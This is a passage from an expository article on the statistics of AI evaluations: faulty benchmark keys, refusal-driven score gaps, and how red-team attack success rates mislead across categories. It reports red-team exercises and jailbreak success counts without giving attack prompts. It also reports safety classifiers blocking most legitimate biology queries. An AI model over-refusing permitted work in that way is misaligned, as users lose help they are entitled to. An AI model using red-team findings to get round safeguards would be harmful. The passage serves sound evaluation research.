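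This kind of selection can also concentrate faults in the subjects where the models are most accurate. Suppose 5% of submitted questions in every subject have wrong answer keys, and the models fail all of them. In a subject where the models correctly answer 90% of the sound questions, only a tenth of those remain, so questions with wrong keys make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 34%, of the remaining set. In a subject where the models correctly answer only half the sound questions, the share is about 10%.

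In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of experts review all 2,500 questions, with AI models as an additional check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On text questions where they changed the question or the answer, seven models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Across all text questions, accuracy rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points.

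Those gains may somewhat overstate how much the faulty keys lowered scores. The reviewers looked at where models disagreed with the key, so they were more likely to examine questions with low scores, and the models' answers may have influenced some of the new keys. Still, the corrections raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science.

A count of confirmed errors also depends on what reviewers can check. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at first, they judged 38% of the biology and medicine answers and 37% of the math answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they classed most answers as uncertain, so the low number of confirmed errors in those subjects is weak evidence that the answer keys are correct.

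### Refused and missing answers

Unlike a wrong answer key, which affects every system that takes the test, a refusal affects only the system that refuses. Comparing systems therefore makes refusals look more like a local weakness.

The MMLU audit may contain an early example. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on human sexuality in the original results and 94% on the sound questions. Dropping faulty questions can't explain this, because the auditors would have had to drop more than 60% of the subject's questions, a higher share than they dropped even in virology. A content filter that blocked questions about sex in the first run would explain it. But GPT-4's score on the same subject fell from 91% to 43%, so there may also have been a software or grading fault.

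The cause is much clearer for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. Anthropic has said it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would stop many legitimate ones. Testers could send a blocked question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count it as a failure.

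*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone checking only that index could easily have missed the problem.

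Together, the two GPQA scores put a lower limit on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, though neither score measures what it knows about science. The 37.6-point difference between them comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It got 55.56% of all the questions right, so it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

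Refusals were even more common when Vals AI tested the next version on SRE Bench. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that older Claude models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The page gives the first two scores below, and the third follows from them.

| How the tester scores refusals | Tasks solved | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models take over | 60 | 262 | 22.9% |
| Tasks with help count as failures | 28 | 262 | 10.7% |
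| Tasks with help are left out | 28 | 67 | 41.8% |

The 42% may not be a fair estimate for the whole benchmark, since the blocked tasks could be harder than the others. Without help, Fable 5.1 might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 195 blocked tasks, so its score without the filter could be between 10.7% and 85.1%. No statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about the tasks the model never finished alone.

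Testing a version of the same model without the filter can show whether the model is able to do the blocked tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, notes that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark whose tasks Fable's classifiers blocked. Counting the blocks as failures would have given Fable 5 a score near zero on tasks that its underlying model could mostly do.

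Filters don't always block the subjects a reader would expect. In a test on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, the blogger seconds0 found that Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of the 15 virology questions and none of the 15 math questions. With so few questions, the difference between the two biology subjects could be chance, but both were clearly blocked more often than math.

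A refusal can also come partway through a task. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on biosecurity benchmarks were almost instant. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. In a table of results, a mid-task refusal looks just like a failed attempt.

Someone who needs help with biology can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do biology. If testers publish the share of items answered in each category and the accuracy on those items, readers can judge helpfulness and ability separately. For a statistical analysis, testers should usually record a refusal as missing. Sharma and colleagues did this when they fitted IRT to models with many missing answers, because scoring those answers as wrong could have created false differences between domains.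 In a safety test like the 400-prompt example, refusals raise the score instead, because they normally count as passes. A filter that blocks every question about chemicals would make that category look safe even if the underlying model weren't.

### Broken environments

Tests of AI agents depend on websites, software tools and automatic graders, and tasks in the same category often share them. One broken component can therefore cause a whole group of tasks to fail.

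In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues describe a case in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. The graders for some tasks looked for particular pieces of a web page's code. When the websites changed, the graders could no longer find them and marked successful attempts as failures. As a result, the benchmark underestimated performance on its Chrome browser tasks by 28%. An agent's developer could easily have mistaken the low score for a weakness in web browsing.

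Lenient grading in one category can also make a strictly graded category look weak by comparison. The same audit found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes, and that KernelBench, which tests low-level code, overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31% because it checked too few unusual inputs. The *SWE-ABS* results suggest that loose tests are especially common among the Sphinx tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so agents' Sphinx scores are probably more inflated than most.

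Time limits can have a similar effect. If one repository's tests take nine minutes to run and the limit is ten, an agent that runs them once will have almost no time left, however good it is at fixing bugs.

Testers can catch many of these faults with two easy checks before they test a real agent. Each task's known correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail every task. Testers should look at both results by category, because 20 broken tasks out of 500 are easy to miss in the overall average but obvious in the category results if they make up a whole category.

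### Finding bad items

Experts can't recheck thousands of questions for every benchmark, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. One sign of a bad question is that strong models tend to get it wrong while weak ones tend to get it right.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) turns this into a method for finding faulty questions. The method starts from the assumption behind most leaderboards, that one total score adequately describes a model. If that is true, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly, so no two questions should be negatively correlated. The method calculates each question's average correlation with all the others, using the tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for right-or-wrong results. Experts then review the questions with the lowest averages.

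The Stanford team applied it to nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed faults in up to 42 of them (84%). Stanford Report's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but it was the highest result for any single benchmark.

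Many of the faults were in the grading. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the grader accepted "$7" as an answer but rejected "$7.00", even though the question wrote prices that way. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote a story about an actual bird got better scores.

To save more of the experts' time, the team had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions along with some models' answers. Of the questions o1 flagged, 98% were faulty. People who checked the same 100 questions judged about 30 of them invalid, nearly all because of grading. If faults are that common, 50 GSM8K questions chosen at random would include about 15 bad ones, so a useful search method has to find many more than that among the 50 it picks.

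The method needs a large and varied group of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. The method also can't flag a question that every model fails, because results that don't vary can't correlate with anything. It would therefore miss the 85 questions that all 29 models failed in the study of Humanity's Last Exam, although a wrong answer key is one of the likelier reasons for such a result.

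Sound questions can also correlate poorly, or even negatively, with the rest of the test if their category measures a separate ability that strong models lack. The method would then flag a real local weakness as a test fault, and a team that deleted the questions without reading them would remove the evidence of that weakness. For this reason, Truong and colleagues leave the final decision to experts.

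Experts disagree too, so a team should decide in advance how many must object to a question for it to count as faulty, and collect their answers before showing them the answer key. For agent tasks, someone should also read the transcripts, which can show whether an agent made a mistake, was blocked by a filter, or completed the task but didn't get credit.

The most direct test is to repair the suspected fault and see whether the failure disappears. The team can rescore the saved responses if only the answer key or the grader was wrong, but has to run the system again if the question or the environment was wrong.

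The team should check every category equally closely, and check passes as well as failures. Suppose it examines only the worst category of the 400-prompt test and finds that two of the five failures were scoring errors. The category's failure rate falls to 15%, and its gap from the rest shrinks from 16 points to 6, so most of the apparent weakness seems to have come from faulty scoring. But if 40% of the failures elsewhere were scoring errors too, the other categories' rate would fall from 9.2% to 5.5%, and the gap would be about 9 points.

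## Why red-team findings look localized

In an ordinary test, every category gets a set of prompts written in advance, and the results include every pass and failure. Red teamers choose where to attack as they go. They work on the kinds of harm they know best or have been asked to check, return to whatever worked, and often record their successes more carefully than their failed attempts. Each of these habits can make a system look weak in one place when it is equally weak everywhere.

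Suppose a red team follows up the 400-prompt test. The testers have seen the table of results, so they make 400 of their 1,000 attempts in the worst category and spread the other 600 over the remaining 19. Every attempt has a 10% chance of success, whatever its category. We should expect 40 successes in the favored category and 60 in the others, or about three each. A report could truthfully state that 40% of the successful attacks came from one category, which had 13 times as many as the average of the others, but only because the testers also made 13 times as many attempts there.

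Readers can correct for this only if the testers counted every attempt, including the failures. If they logged all 40 successes in the favored category but only 160 of the 360 failed attempts, the success rate there would appear to be 20% instead of 10%.

Some red-teaming covers only one type of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how two outside firms tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards with more than 13,000 requests and prompts between them. If sorted by type of harm, the firms' findings would all fall under cybersecurity, because that is what Anthropic asked the firms to test.

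### Returning to what worked

Effort can also become uneven without anyone planning it. Suppose the 20 categories are equally easy to attack and the red team starts out equally likely to choose any of them. Each success adds as much weight to its category as that category had at the start, which makes the testers more likely to return to it. In the long run, this process, called a Pólya urn, gives the luckiest category an average of 18% of the attempts and the unluckiest about 0.25%, compared with 5% each under an even split. A few lucky early attempts decide which category gets the most, and the successes follow the same pattern.

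Dividing successes by attempts removes most of this effect, but testers can still distort the rates by choosing when to stop. If they attack each of 20 categories until the first success, and the true success rate is 10% in every category, they will get 20 successes in about 200 attempts. The overall rate is then about right, but the category rates average 26%. In about two categories the first attack should succeed, giving a rate of 100%, and in about two more the second should, giving 50%. Anytime-valid tests, which stay valid whenever the testers stop, avoid this problem.

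Successes in large public competitions can be distributed very unevenly among participants. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan's public record of its safety results, covers a November 2026 challenge in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, the company's term for successful attacks. Only 1,179 participants achieved any breaks, averaging 133 each. If a few of the most productive participants preferred one type of harm, that preference alone could easily have given it the most breaks.

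The company counted attempts as well as breaks, so we can at least calculate the overall rate, which was 2.8%. But we shouldn't treat the 5.7 million attempts as independent. Someone who finds an attack that works will probably try it again, and the later successes add little new information about the model.

### Attempts per goal

The attack success rate counts goals achieved, not attacks that worked, and as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

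1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 99% |

If a goal counts as a success when any attempt works, a system with a 2% chance of failing per attempt will have an attack success rate of 10% in a category where testers try each goal five times, and 64% where they try 50 times. Differences in the number of attempts can even make the stronger of two categories look weaker. A category with a 1% chance of failure per attempt and 50 attempts per goal will have about four times the attack success rate of one with a 2% chance and five attempts.

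Published comparisons have made this mistake. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on one model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses for each goal, and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each response had just a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

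Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 prompts from a 2024 study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which had reported that one Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 31% of them when it answered each prompt once, with no attack method. When Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 responses to each prompt, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the prompts. The judges and settings differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the repeated sampling probably explains much of the gap.

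These examples compare attack methods or numbers of attempts. An appendix to the paper discusses comparisons between risk areas, where the main worry is that nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. The argument here goes further by applying the paper's points about attempts and judge errors to categories within one system.

The appendix also describes a case where comparing risk areas makes sense. If the prompts in each area represent what users ask, a difference in success rates reflects a real difference in how often the system misbehaves in use. The system still may not be inherently weaker in the area where it misbehaves more often, because users may make harder requests there.

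Solving the formula for p corrects for repeated attempts only if every goal in the category is equally hard. For example, two categories could each have an average success rate of 2% for a single attempt. In the first, every goal has a 2% chance. In the second, attempts always succeed on one goal in 50 and never on the others. With 50 attempts per goal, at least one attempt would succeed on about 64% of the goals in the first category, but still only 2% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this. For one Llama 2 model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 responses varied widely, because the settings changed how the chances of success were spread across the prompts.

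The safest approach is to record every attempt and compare categories at the same number of attempts, K. OpenAI does something similar in its multi-turn attacker tests of GPT-6 Astra, reporting how often the model resists every attack as the number of attempts rises, so readers can see results for more than one K.

### Prompts that aren't clearly harmful

A red team can also succeed by getting an answer that breaks no rule. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. They reported that attacks in the "Political Activities" category succeeded most often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80% of the time, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited such activities.

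Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the version of the policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two would clearly not, and answering the other seven would be borderline. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have an attack success rate of 90%, which would make it look as if the model failed badly in this category.

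Many of the prompts begin with "Can you" and omit details needed to fulfill the request. A model can answer with a confirmation that it can help or with a request for more information. Llama 3 answered both of the clearly non-violating prompts with a request for more information, and it refused the only clearly violating one.

The seven borderline cases are debatable because the policy banned "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it. Someone who reads that broadly could count general advice on campaign messages as a violation. Depending on the reading, between one and eight of the ten prompts are valid, which is too wide a range to conclude whether politics was the models' weakest area.

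A high success rate without any attack can be a sign that a category's prompts are not clearly harmful. In the same study, requests made without an attack succeeded 80% to 94% of the time in some categories, including adult content, where one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a system refuses most harmful requests but answers nearly everything in one category, testers should reread that category's prompts before concluding that the system's safety training missed the subject.

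### Judges that make more mistakes in some categories

Even with valid prompts, the judge may score one category less accurately than another. Let α be the true attack success rate with one attempt per goal. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

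TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in every category, and the judge detects 90% of these successes in each. In a category where the judge's false-positive rate is 2%, the apparent success rate is 4.5% + 1.9%, or about 6%. In a category where it is 15%, the apparent success rate is 4.5% + 14.3%, or about 19%. The second category appears about three times as vulnerable, but about three-quarters of its recorded successes are safe responses.

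The judge's false-positive rate could differ between categories if safe answers in one category tend to contain alarming words. A refusal to explain how to make a poison may mention the poison and its effects, while a refusal to write an insult doesn't have to repeat the insult. For hate speech and stereotyping, people disagree about what counts as harmful, so it may be unclear which of the judge's decisions are errors.

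The evidence that judges vary this much comes from comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. If changing the judge can change which of two models looks weaker, it can probably also change which of two categories does.

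A judge with the same overall accuracy in both categories can still mislead. If half of all attacks succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time, its expected success rate could be 60% in one category, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and 46% in another, with rates of 76% and 16%. Testers therefore need to estimate both error rates separately for each category, by having people check a sample of the responses judged safe as well as those judged harmful. They can then correct the apparent rate:

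α = (apparent rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this correction brings both categories back to 5%. It is uncertain, because a false-positive rate of 15% estimated from 100 safe responses would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, attacks on a perfectly safe system will appear to succeed for 64% of goals after 50 attempts at each. The calculation is the same as before, but uses the judge's error rate instead of the system's.

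The rules for what counts as a success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. One of the firms that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards spent about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged that one was work its policy permits, six had produced no working exploit, and the other four had produced one only with help from a second, less capable model. The count is 11, 4 or 0, depending on whether we include every candidate, every working exploit, or only exploits by Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic's reasons are specific and may well be right, but a review that covers only reported successes can only lower a category's count.

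*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that Chouldechova and colleagues don't identify which gaps in red-team evidence more data would close. More attempts would reduce the noise in each of the cases above but would not make a harmless prompt harmful or correct a biased judge.

### Category tables in current safety reports

Safety reports and trackers from 2026 vary in how much a reader can check. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker compares how well models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons and with biological weapons. It uses the chance of a break in one attempt for both categories, which avoids the problem of unequal K. The page gives no intervals or numbers of attempts, but we can estimate how many independent attempts each category would need for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

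| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts needed in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 720 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 2,100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 17,000 |

All three models did worse on biology, so the biology attacks may be harder to resist. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is twice as high for biology, while Gemini's two rates are almost the same. That looks like a local weakness in Astra, but a better test is to compare its gap with the other models' gaps, which would take even more attempts.

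For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a 95% interval for each of three categories of attack: biological, violence and cybersecurity. In a separate test with images, it notes that a decline on hate was not statistically significant. Both practices help readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. However, attacker models wrote the prompts in the three categories to defeat earlier GPT models. If the attacker models were better at writing prompts about biology than about violence, refusal rates would differ for that reason, and the intervals wouldn't show it.

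The system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, has a table of safety scores for four successive models, but it doesn't give prompt counts or uncertainty intervals. The prompts are deliberately challenging, so the newest model may have scored lower on gore (70.3%) than on extremism (94.3%) because the gore prompts were harder, not because it handles gore worse. Changes in a category's score from one model to the next are more informative, because the prompts' difficulty affects both models.

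On extremism, the four models scored 100%, 98.1%, 100% and 94.3%. If each score is a simple share of prompts, the smallest set that fits all four has 53 prompts, with zero, one, zero and three failures. The fourth model's three new failures would be weak evidence of a decline, since three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The scores would also fit 106 prompts and six new failures, which would all go in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time. Whether the drop is significant therefore depends on the number of prompts, which the table omits. Even with 106 prompts, the drop wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven categories.

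The decline on gore, from 86.7% to 70.3%, is more convincing. The four gore scores are consistent with a set of 128 prompts. If the set was that size, the decline is more than three standard errors and would remain significant after correcting for 20 categories.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests in tests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic gives margins of error only for the overall rates (±0.73 and ±0.16 points), and the gap is statistically significant whether these are standard errors or 95% intervals. Illegal substances account for most of the gap, but Anthropic doesn't give the scores or the number of prompts for that area.

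If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, one area would have to fall by at least 13 points to account for more than half of the 1.67-point overall gap. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance with 100 independent prompts. But if the prompts were translations of one another, the seven languages would add much less information than seven separate sets. Anthropic's claim is plausible, particularly because its reviewers describe a consistent pattern in the responses, but a reader can't test it without the counts.

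The finding also depends on how people use the model. On the claude.ai website, where the model has standing instructions for handling harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. The deficit on illegal substances is therefore mainly a concern for developers who use the model without them.

Anthropic added a set of tests on influence operations to its longer simulated conversations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. Conversations from the same scenario will tend to succeed or fail together. If the intraclass correlation were 0.5, the 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

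In the same report, a testing company's automated attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It succeeded twice, both times on dual-use questions. Two successes would fall in the same group about half the time by chance, so this is little evidence that the safeguards are weaker for dual-use questions.

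### Proof that a failure exists

Many red teamers would reply that they never meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that much red teaming works as an "existence proof", which gives developers examples of bad behavior, including kinds they hadn't thought to look for. One verified case of a model giving serious help with a weapon shows that the model can do so. The developer can start investigating without knowing how many attempts it took, although that number may matter in deciding what to repair first.

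A successful attack shows that a system can fail in a particular way. Showing that the system is especially weak there also requires evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a red team gets a system to assist with fraud in 10 of 400 attempts and to encourage self-harm in none of 32. The ten successes prove that the system can assist with fraud. But if the true success rate were 2.5% in both categories, 32 attempts would produce no successes 44% of the time.

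A category may have no findings only because few people attacked it. With no successes in 32 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 9% at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to attackers of similar skill. If a team of fraud specialists fails 300 times at a biological attack, that shows little about what a biologist could do.

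## Confirming a suspected weakness with fresh data

The results that raised a suspicion can't also confirm it. A team that suspects a local weakness needs new items, and a plan made before anyone sees how the system does on them:

1. Write down the suspected slice and its boundary.
2. Collect new items by a rule that ignores how the system performs on them.
3. Collect matched items from outside the slice.
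4. Fix the scoring.
5. Test once.

Writing down the category's boundary stops the team from moving it later. If the suspected category is fraud, someone has to decide whether fake reviews and tax evasion count, and anyone who decides after seeing the results will be tempted to count the failures and leave out the passes. The description should also match what the team suspects. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluations, and found that almost all of the 17 kinds of slice in use came from existing labels or simple computations such as text length. A team that suspects a weakness on "requests that disguise a crime as office work" shouldn't switch to "prompts containing the word invoice" just because those are easier to search for.

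The people writing the new prompts should work from the description of the suspected weakness, not from the prompts that failed, or they will produce close copies of the failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a study of which parts of a language model drive its errors, is a good example of fixing a rule early. It drew its idea from only eleven failures on eight questions, turned the idea into an exact selection rule, and froze the rule before evaluating it on other questions. The rule also specified when the data were too thin to give an answer. A confirmation plan could do the same, for instance by drawing no conclusion if reviewers reject more than a tenth of the new prompts.

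The items from outside the slice provide a failure rate for comparison, since a high rate in the slice alone could reflect general failure. They should match the slice's items in length, format and difficulty for comparable systems. The team should run both sets at the same time, so that any update the developer has made to the system since the first test affects both.

Fixing the scoring means deciding on the answer key or rubric, the judge, the number of attempts per prompt and how to score refusals. Changing any of these can shift a category's failure rate by more than the gap under investigation.

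The team should test only once because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 33 fresh prompts and a true failure rate of 10%, seven or more failures occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the team tests three such samples, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 12%. Combining the 33 fresh prompts with the worst category's original 20 raises it to 23%. Significance at the 5% level then requires ten failures in 53 prompts, but the original 20 already include five, so only five more are needed among the fresh prompts.

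### How many fresh prompts

Suppose the team wants to tell a true failure rate of p₁ from a rate of p₀. By the normal approximation, the number of prompts it needs is

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and z_β on the power, which is the chance of detecting a weakness of that size. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the values are 1.645 and 0.842. A one-sided test is reasonable here because the team predicted the direction in advance.

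For the worst category in the 400-prompt test, p₁ is 25% and p₀ is 10%, so n is (0.858/0.15)², or about 33. If the team doesn't suspect a particular category and tests all 20 with a Bonferroni correction, z_α rises to 2.807.

| What the team wants to detect | Fresh prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 25% against a known 10%, one named category | 33 |
| 25% against a known 10%, all 20 categories with Bonferroni | 65 each, or 1,300 |
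| 25% against 10% in an equal number of matched outside prompts | 79 in each group, or 158 |
| 18% against a known 10%, one named category | 105 |
| 15% against a known 10%, one named category | 253 |

Naming one category in advance therefore reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of about 40. The normal approximation is rough for small counts, so it slightly underestimates how many prompts are needed. An exact binomial test needs 40 prompts for one named category, and about 80 per category to test all 20.

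The last two rows matter because 25% is probably an overestimate. Some of the worst category's failures are likely due to chance, and partial pooling with a Beta(4, 36) prior estimated its true rate at closer to 15%. If so, a test with 33 prompts would confirm the weakness only about 22% of the time, and a team that took a failure to confirm it as evidence of no weakness would usually be wrong. The team should decide on the smallest weakness worth acting on and use enough prompts to detect it reliably.

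All of these numbers apply only if the prompts are independent. With five versions of each template and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the required number of prompts rises from 33 to 99, drawn from about 20 templates.

### Splitting the old data or collecting new

An easier option is to divide the original items at random, look for weak slices in one part, and test those slices on the other. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), which deals with subgroups in medical data, uses a quarter of the sample to choose the subgroups and the other three-quarters to test them.

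Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how many suspected differences a test on held-out prompts can rule out. They compared language models before and after a modification, using 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. For each group, one language model read about 20 pairs of responses and described how the two versions differed. A second language model, which was not told which version had produced each response, then tried to use the description to tell the versions apart on prompts the first had not seen. They applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the groups.

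| Modification | Descriptions written | Average number that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 135 | 108 |
| Editing ten facts | 135 | 41 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 135 | 0 |

The first model always wrote a description, even when there was no difference to describe. In the last row it wrote 135, and none passed the second stage. Without that stage, a reader would have had a long list of side effects and no way to tell that it was worthless. But passing doesn't establish that every part of a description is right. Pope and colleagues point out that one description often combines several differences, and passes if the combination as a whole helps to identify the model.

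They also kept all responses to the same prompt on the same side of the split. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) says that a split has to keep clusters whole, so prompts that share a template should stay together. It also warns that splitting reduces power and that a different random split can give a different answer. The number of descriptions that held up after the factual edits had a standard deviation of 12 across runs.

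Splitting a small evaluation in half usually leaves too little power to confirm a weakness. Half of the 400-prompt test would have ten prompts per category. Even if the first half pointed to the right category, the second half would need at least four failures in ten prompts for significance. A category with a true failure rate of 25% would reach that only 22% of the time. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) found splitting effective from about 10,000 observations.

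Splitting the data also doesn't work once someone has seen the full table. The worst category has five failures in 20, so a random half will contain 2.5 failures on average, and the "held-out" rate will be about 25% whatever the true rate is.

Collecting new data lets the team choose the sample size and fix faulty prompts. If the team instead splits an old test in two, both halves share the same faults. Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes (2013), in *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial*, used simulations to reach a similar conclusion about medicine. When a drug had failed overall but seemed to help one subgroup, relying on that trial alone substantially raised the risk of a false claim, and replicating the finding in a new trial improved the evidence. For an evaluation of a few hundred items, new data are nearly always the better choice. Splitting makes more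 sense when the benchmark is large or each new item needs a scarce expert.

### Matched edits

Even when fresh data confirm a difference in failure rates, the rates come from different items, some of which may be harder for other reasons. A matched edit, such as rewriting a spreadsheet prompt as prose, changes only the suspected feature, so each request can be compared with its own edited version.

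In the earlier spreadsheet example, suppose rewriting the 40 prompts as prose cuts the failures from 12 to four, and that nine prompts failed only as spreadsheets and one failed only as prose. McNemar's test compares these two counts and ignores the 30 prompts whose result stayed the same. If the format made no difference, each of the ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of at least nine to one in that direction would occur about 1% of the time. The team should also turn prose prompts into spreadsheets, because if the format causes failures, adding it should produce them.

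Any rewrite might change the system's behavior, even one that keeps the suspected feature. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which diagnoses failures of AI agents on long security tasks, controls for this with a placebo. It runs each task three times, once with no extra message, once with a message aimed at the suspected obstacle, and once with a similarly structured message that contains no useful guidance. For the spreadsheet prompts, a placebo edit could reword the request and rearrange the columns but keep the spreadsheet. If the failures also disappear after that edit, the spreadsheet format was not causing them.

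Most teams now use language models to make the edits, and the models often change more than the instructions ask for. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model introduced flaws into papers, and human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect but only 79.4% were minimal. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying the models that score answers during training, detects such side effects with a second rewrite that reverses the first. If the first rewrite had changed only the target feature, the scores should have returned to their original values, but they didn't. *RATE* therefore compares the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten text instead of the original, so that a model has rewritten both texts.

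Checking each edit also helps. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can flag an edit as impossible, and another model judges each rewrite. A rewrite that fails can be corrected once and is discarded if it fails again. The judge should not be given the tested system's responses, because discarding rewrites could then bias the test toward one result.

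A successful edit is much better evidence about cause than a difference in rates, but as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) argues, an intervention that reduces errors shows that the system is sensitive to that intervention, not that the changed part is the only cause. For example, rewriting a table as prose might help because the system misreads tables, or because its safety training contained few of them. Edits also work better for format, language or length than for subject, since changing a request about fraud into one about poison changes the rest of the request too. And because edits reuse existing prompts, they can't show how common the weakness is among new ones.

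### Auditing by betting

The fixed plan suits a team that suspects one specific weakness. Many testers instead choose each item after seeing the last result and stop when they think they've seen enough, which makes an ordinary significance test invalid. If someone checks after every item and never has to stop, the p-value will eventually fall below 5% even if the suspected weakness doesn't exist.

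*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that remains valid under this kind of searching. It uses two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null is that every subgroup making up at least a share ε of the inputs has an accuracy of at least q. Rejecting it means at least one such subgroup falls below q. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search method will reach subgroups with accuracy below q within a budget of m items and stay there. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

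To test the model's null, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system will do badly on the next item. Before each item, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws an item from it at random and stakes the wealth. The simplest bet multiplies the wealth by

(probability of the result if the accuracy is q − δ) / (probability of the result if the accuracy is q)

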